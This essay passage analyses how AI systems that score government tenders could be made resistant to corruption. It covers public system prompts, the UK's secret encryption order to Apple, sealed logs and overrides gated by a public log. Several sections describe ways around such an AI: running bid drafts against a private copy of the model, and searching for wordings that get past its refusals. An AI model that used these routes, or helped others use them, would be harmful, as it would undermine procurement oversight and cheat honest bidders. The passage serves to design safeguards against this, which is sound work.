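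Even with automatic publication, a company could still publish one prompt and use another. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* relies on whistleblower protection and the law to deter this, since regulators and investors punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. That may be enough for a large company with many employees, but it is less reassuring in a ministry where only three people know about the second prompt and the minister can dismiss all of them.

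Companies can also stop publishing their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed xAI as regularly releasing its prompts, but in April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to systems that customers build on Claude, so a backer could not learn from them what a ministry had written in its own prompt.

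People noticed both Grok episodes because Grok was giving bizarre answers in public. An edit that adds ten points to one firm's bids would not attract that attention.

### Britain's secret order to Apple

Apple once had a tied-hands excuse that was plainly true. Customers who switch on its Advanced Data Protection hold the only keys to the iCloud data it covers. If police bring a warrant for that data, Apple can honestly reply that it cannot carry it out, as Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains.

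The British government responded by trying to make the excuse untrue. Under a 2016 law, the Home Secretary can issue a "technical capability notice" requiring a company to be able to remove encryption that it applied. The law also bars the company from revealing the notice, even to the US Congress, according to FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025). In February 2025, the Washington Post revealed that Apple had received a notice. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users that month rather than build a back door.

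A judicial commissioner has to approve such notices, so a minister can't act alone. But the public learned of this one only from a leak. Extra keyholders don't help outsiders much if the law forbids all of them to speak. A government with a similar law could order a developer to sign an update in secret. The other keyholders would be better protected if some were abroad, or if the AI accepted only updates already in a public log.

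The government then tried to keep the lawsuit secret too, asking the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, not even to list the hearing. Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings* reported that the tribunal refused. In August 2025 the United States said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand (Computer Weekly, *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*). By October there were reports of a new order limited to British users, which the digital rights group EFF (2025) said was no better.

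Officials still would not say whether any notice existed, and a freedom-of-information ruling, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), allowed them to neither confirm nor deny holding information about one. The tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that Apple had received a notice, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). The order still stands, the feature is still unavailable in Britain, and a final hearing is likely in 2027 (TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*).

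Official confirmation came 21 months after the leak, long after a road tender would have ended. But customers could see at once that Apple had withdrawn the feature. A developer secretly ordered to weaken a procurement AI could likewise stop supplying it. Everyone, including the magnate, would then know that the minister had lost her excuse.

### A second AI, or an official with a spreadsheet

If the treasury pays only for awards that come with a proof from a logged version, the minister can't let a second AI choose the winner, but she could still use one to improve the magnate's bid. An official with a private copy of the approved model could run drafts of the bid through it until one scored 91, then tell the magnate which draft to submit. The approved AI would score that bid correctly and have no reason to refuse. The ministry could remove this advantage by letting every bidder test drafts.

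Governments could track large AI chips, but Aarne and Petrie accept that people would probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. An AI needs very little computing power to help with one bid, and a loyal official could help without using any.

Officials write the criteria and decide who may bid, and they can also approve extra payments after a contract is signed. The magnate could submit an honest low bid, win, and then charge the ministry $3 million for "unforeseen" drainage. An AI that only scores bids would not review this charge. The ministry could send contract changes through the same AI and log, and the treasury could refuse to pay for any change missing from the log.

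But the minister could still repay him with something unrelated to roads, such as planning permission for a hotel. No design for a procurement AI prevents that. At best, she can say "I can't get you this contract", which is a much weaker excuse than "I can't help you", because a backer who believes it may ask for the planning permission instead.

### Proving a refusal without recording the request

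A company that pays for an AI's answers can check which model produced them because it has a copy of its own questions. But the magnate makes his request over dinner, and neither he nor the minister wants a written record of it. She can get proof that the AI refused only if her staff type the request in, which would create evidence that her ministry tried to rig a tender.

Published test results avoid this difficulty because they don't require anyone to incriminate themselves. An outside body can send invented improper requests to the approved model, using the ministry's system prompt, and report how many the model refused.

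The tests are also much better evidence than one recorded refusal. Even an AI that gives in to 95% of improper requests will refuse one in 20, so a single refusal is weak evidence against an AI being that compliant. If an AI gives in with probability f each time and the attempts are independent, it refuses n requests in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. In the earlier example, where the minister's staff could try ten wordings, the AI had to refuse about 97.8% of requests to keep the ally from pressing. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers would need about 135 refusals in a row. For a favour worth ten times as much, they would need nearly 1,500. These numbers also assume that the tests resemble what the minister's staff would try, and her staff may be more inventive than the testers.

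The magnate might be more convinced if he could test the AI himself. If the weights and system prompt are public, he can run it on a rented computer and see it refuse requests he has worded himself, using invented names. But he can also keep trying until he finds a wording that works, then pass it to the minister. An auditor could instead run a test service that limits the number of attempts and reports any successful wording to the keyholders so they can fix the weakness. The magnate would then have to trust the auditor with his questions.

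*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device, the flexHEG, that could show that its use up to some date had always complied with a set of rules, without revealing anything else, including any requests. With flexHEGs, the ministry's machines could certify every month that they had run only the approved version and had scored each bid exactly once, which would rule out repeated attempts on those machines. But this works only for rules that a chip can check, and a chip can't check whether anyone asked for a favour.

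The ministry could also record every request to the AI and keep the records sealed. *Technical Options* compares such logs to an aircraft's black box, which investigators open only after an accident, and also suggests releasing them after a delay. The minister could then tell her backer, "I can't even ask it without leaving a record for the prosecutors." This may be a better excuse than the refusal itself, because it holds even if he thinks the AI would comply with the right wording. Public weights make the AI's refusals easier to check, but they weaken this excuse if her staff can find that wording on a private copy first.

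### An override that works only in public

The minister still needs a way to correct the AI after a flood or a misplaced decimal point. Laws that let finance ministers overrule a central bank require them to publish the order. Software could go further and prevent the override from taking effect until it is public.

The procurement system would accept an override only with a receipt from the public log, much as a browser can require proof that a website's certificate has been publicly logged. The entry would name the tender, the firm, the official, the change and the reason, and the permission would expire with that tender. To raise the magnate's score from 71 to 91, the minister would first have to publish both scores next to the name of the magnate's firm. For ordinary corrections, the system could also wait two days so that other bidders could object. An override for an urgent flood repair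 could take effect as soon as the entry appeared.

Recording overrides works only if someone reads the log. If the ministry published 300 overrides a year, nearly all of them to correct typing errors, one made as a favour could pass unnoticed. The audit office could look for firms that benefit from overrides unusually often, and the ministry could reduce the number of overrides by fixing whatever causes so many errors.

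### When officials need secrecy

Officials could object that some overrides can't be public. Suppose the police suspect a bidder of bribery and want his firm to stay in the tender while they collect evidence. A published order would warn him. Security agencies go further. In the Apple case, the Home Secretary argued that merely confirming or denying that a notice existed would damage national security, and Apple and the campaign groups replied that everyone already knew about it (tribunal judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

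The tribunal confirmed that the notice existed but kept some details secret. A log of overrides could do the same. It could show at once that a sealed order exists and publish the text after two years. A hash of the text, published at the start, would stop officials from rewriting their reasons later. An outside committee could read the order immediately. If the log showed no sealed orders all year, and the system accepted no order without a receipt, a backer would know that nobody had used this route.

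The tribunal also excluded Apple and the campaign groups from part of the hearing so that it could hear arguments about secret material, and it instructed a lawyer to make their case in their absence. A losing bidder who may not see a sealed order could have a similar representative.

Secret oversight can shrink until it hardly restrains anyone. US law normally requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about covert action. But in "extraordinary circumstances" the president can tell only eight members of Congress, and Patell and Guest warn that this and other exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. If the only people who can read a sealed order are a few members of the minister's own party, her backer will see little difference between that order and a secret override.

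A ministry that repairs roads could probably do without sealed orders and send the rare sensitive contract to the defence ministry. If it keeps them, the magnate will want to know what counts as security, and whether his road could qualify by passing an army base.
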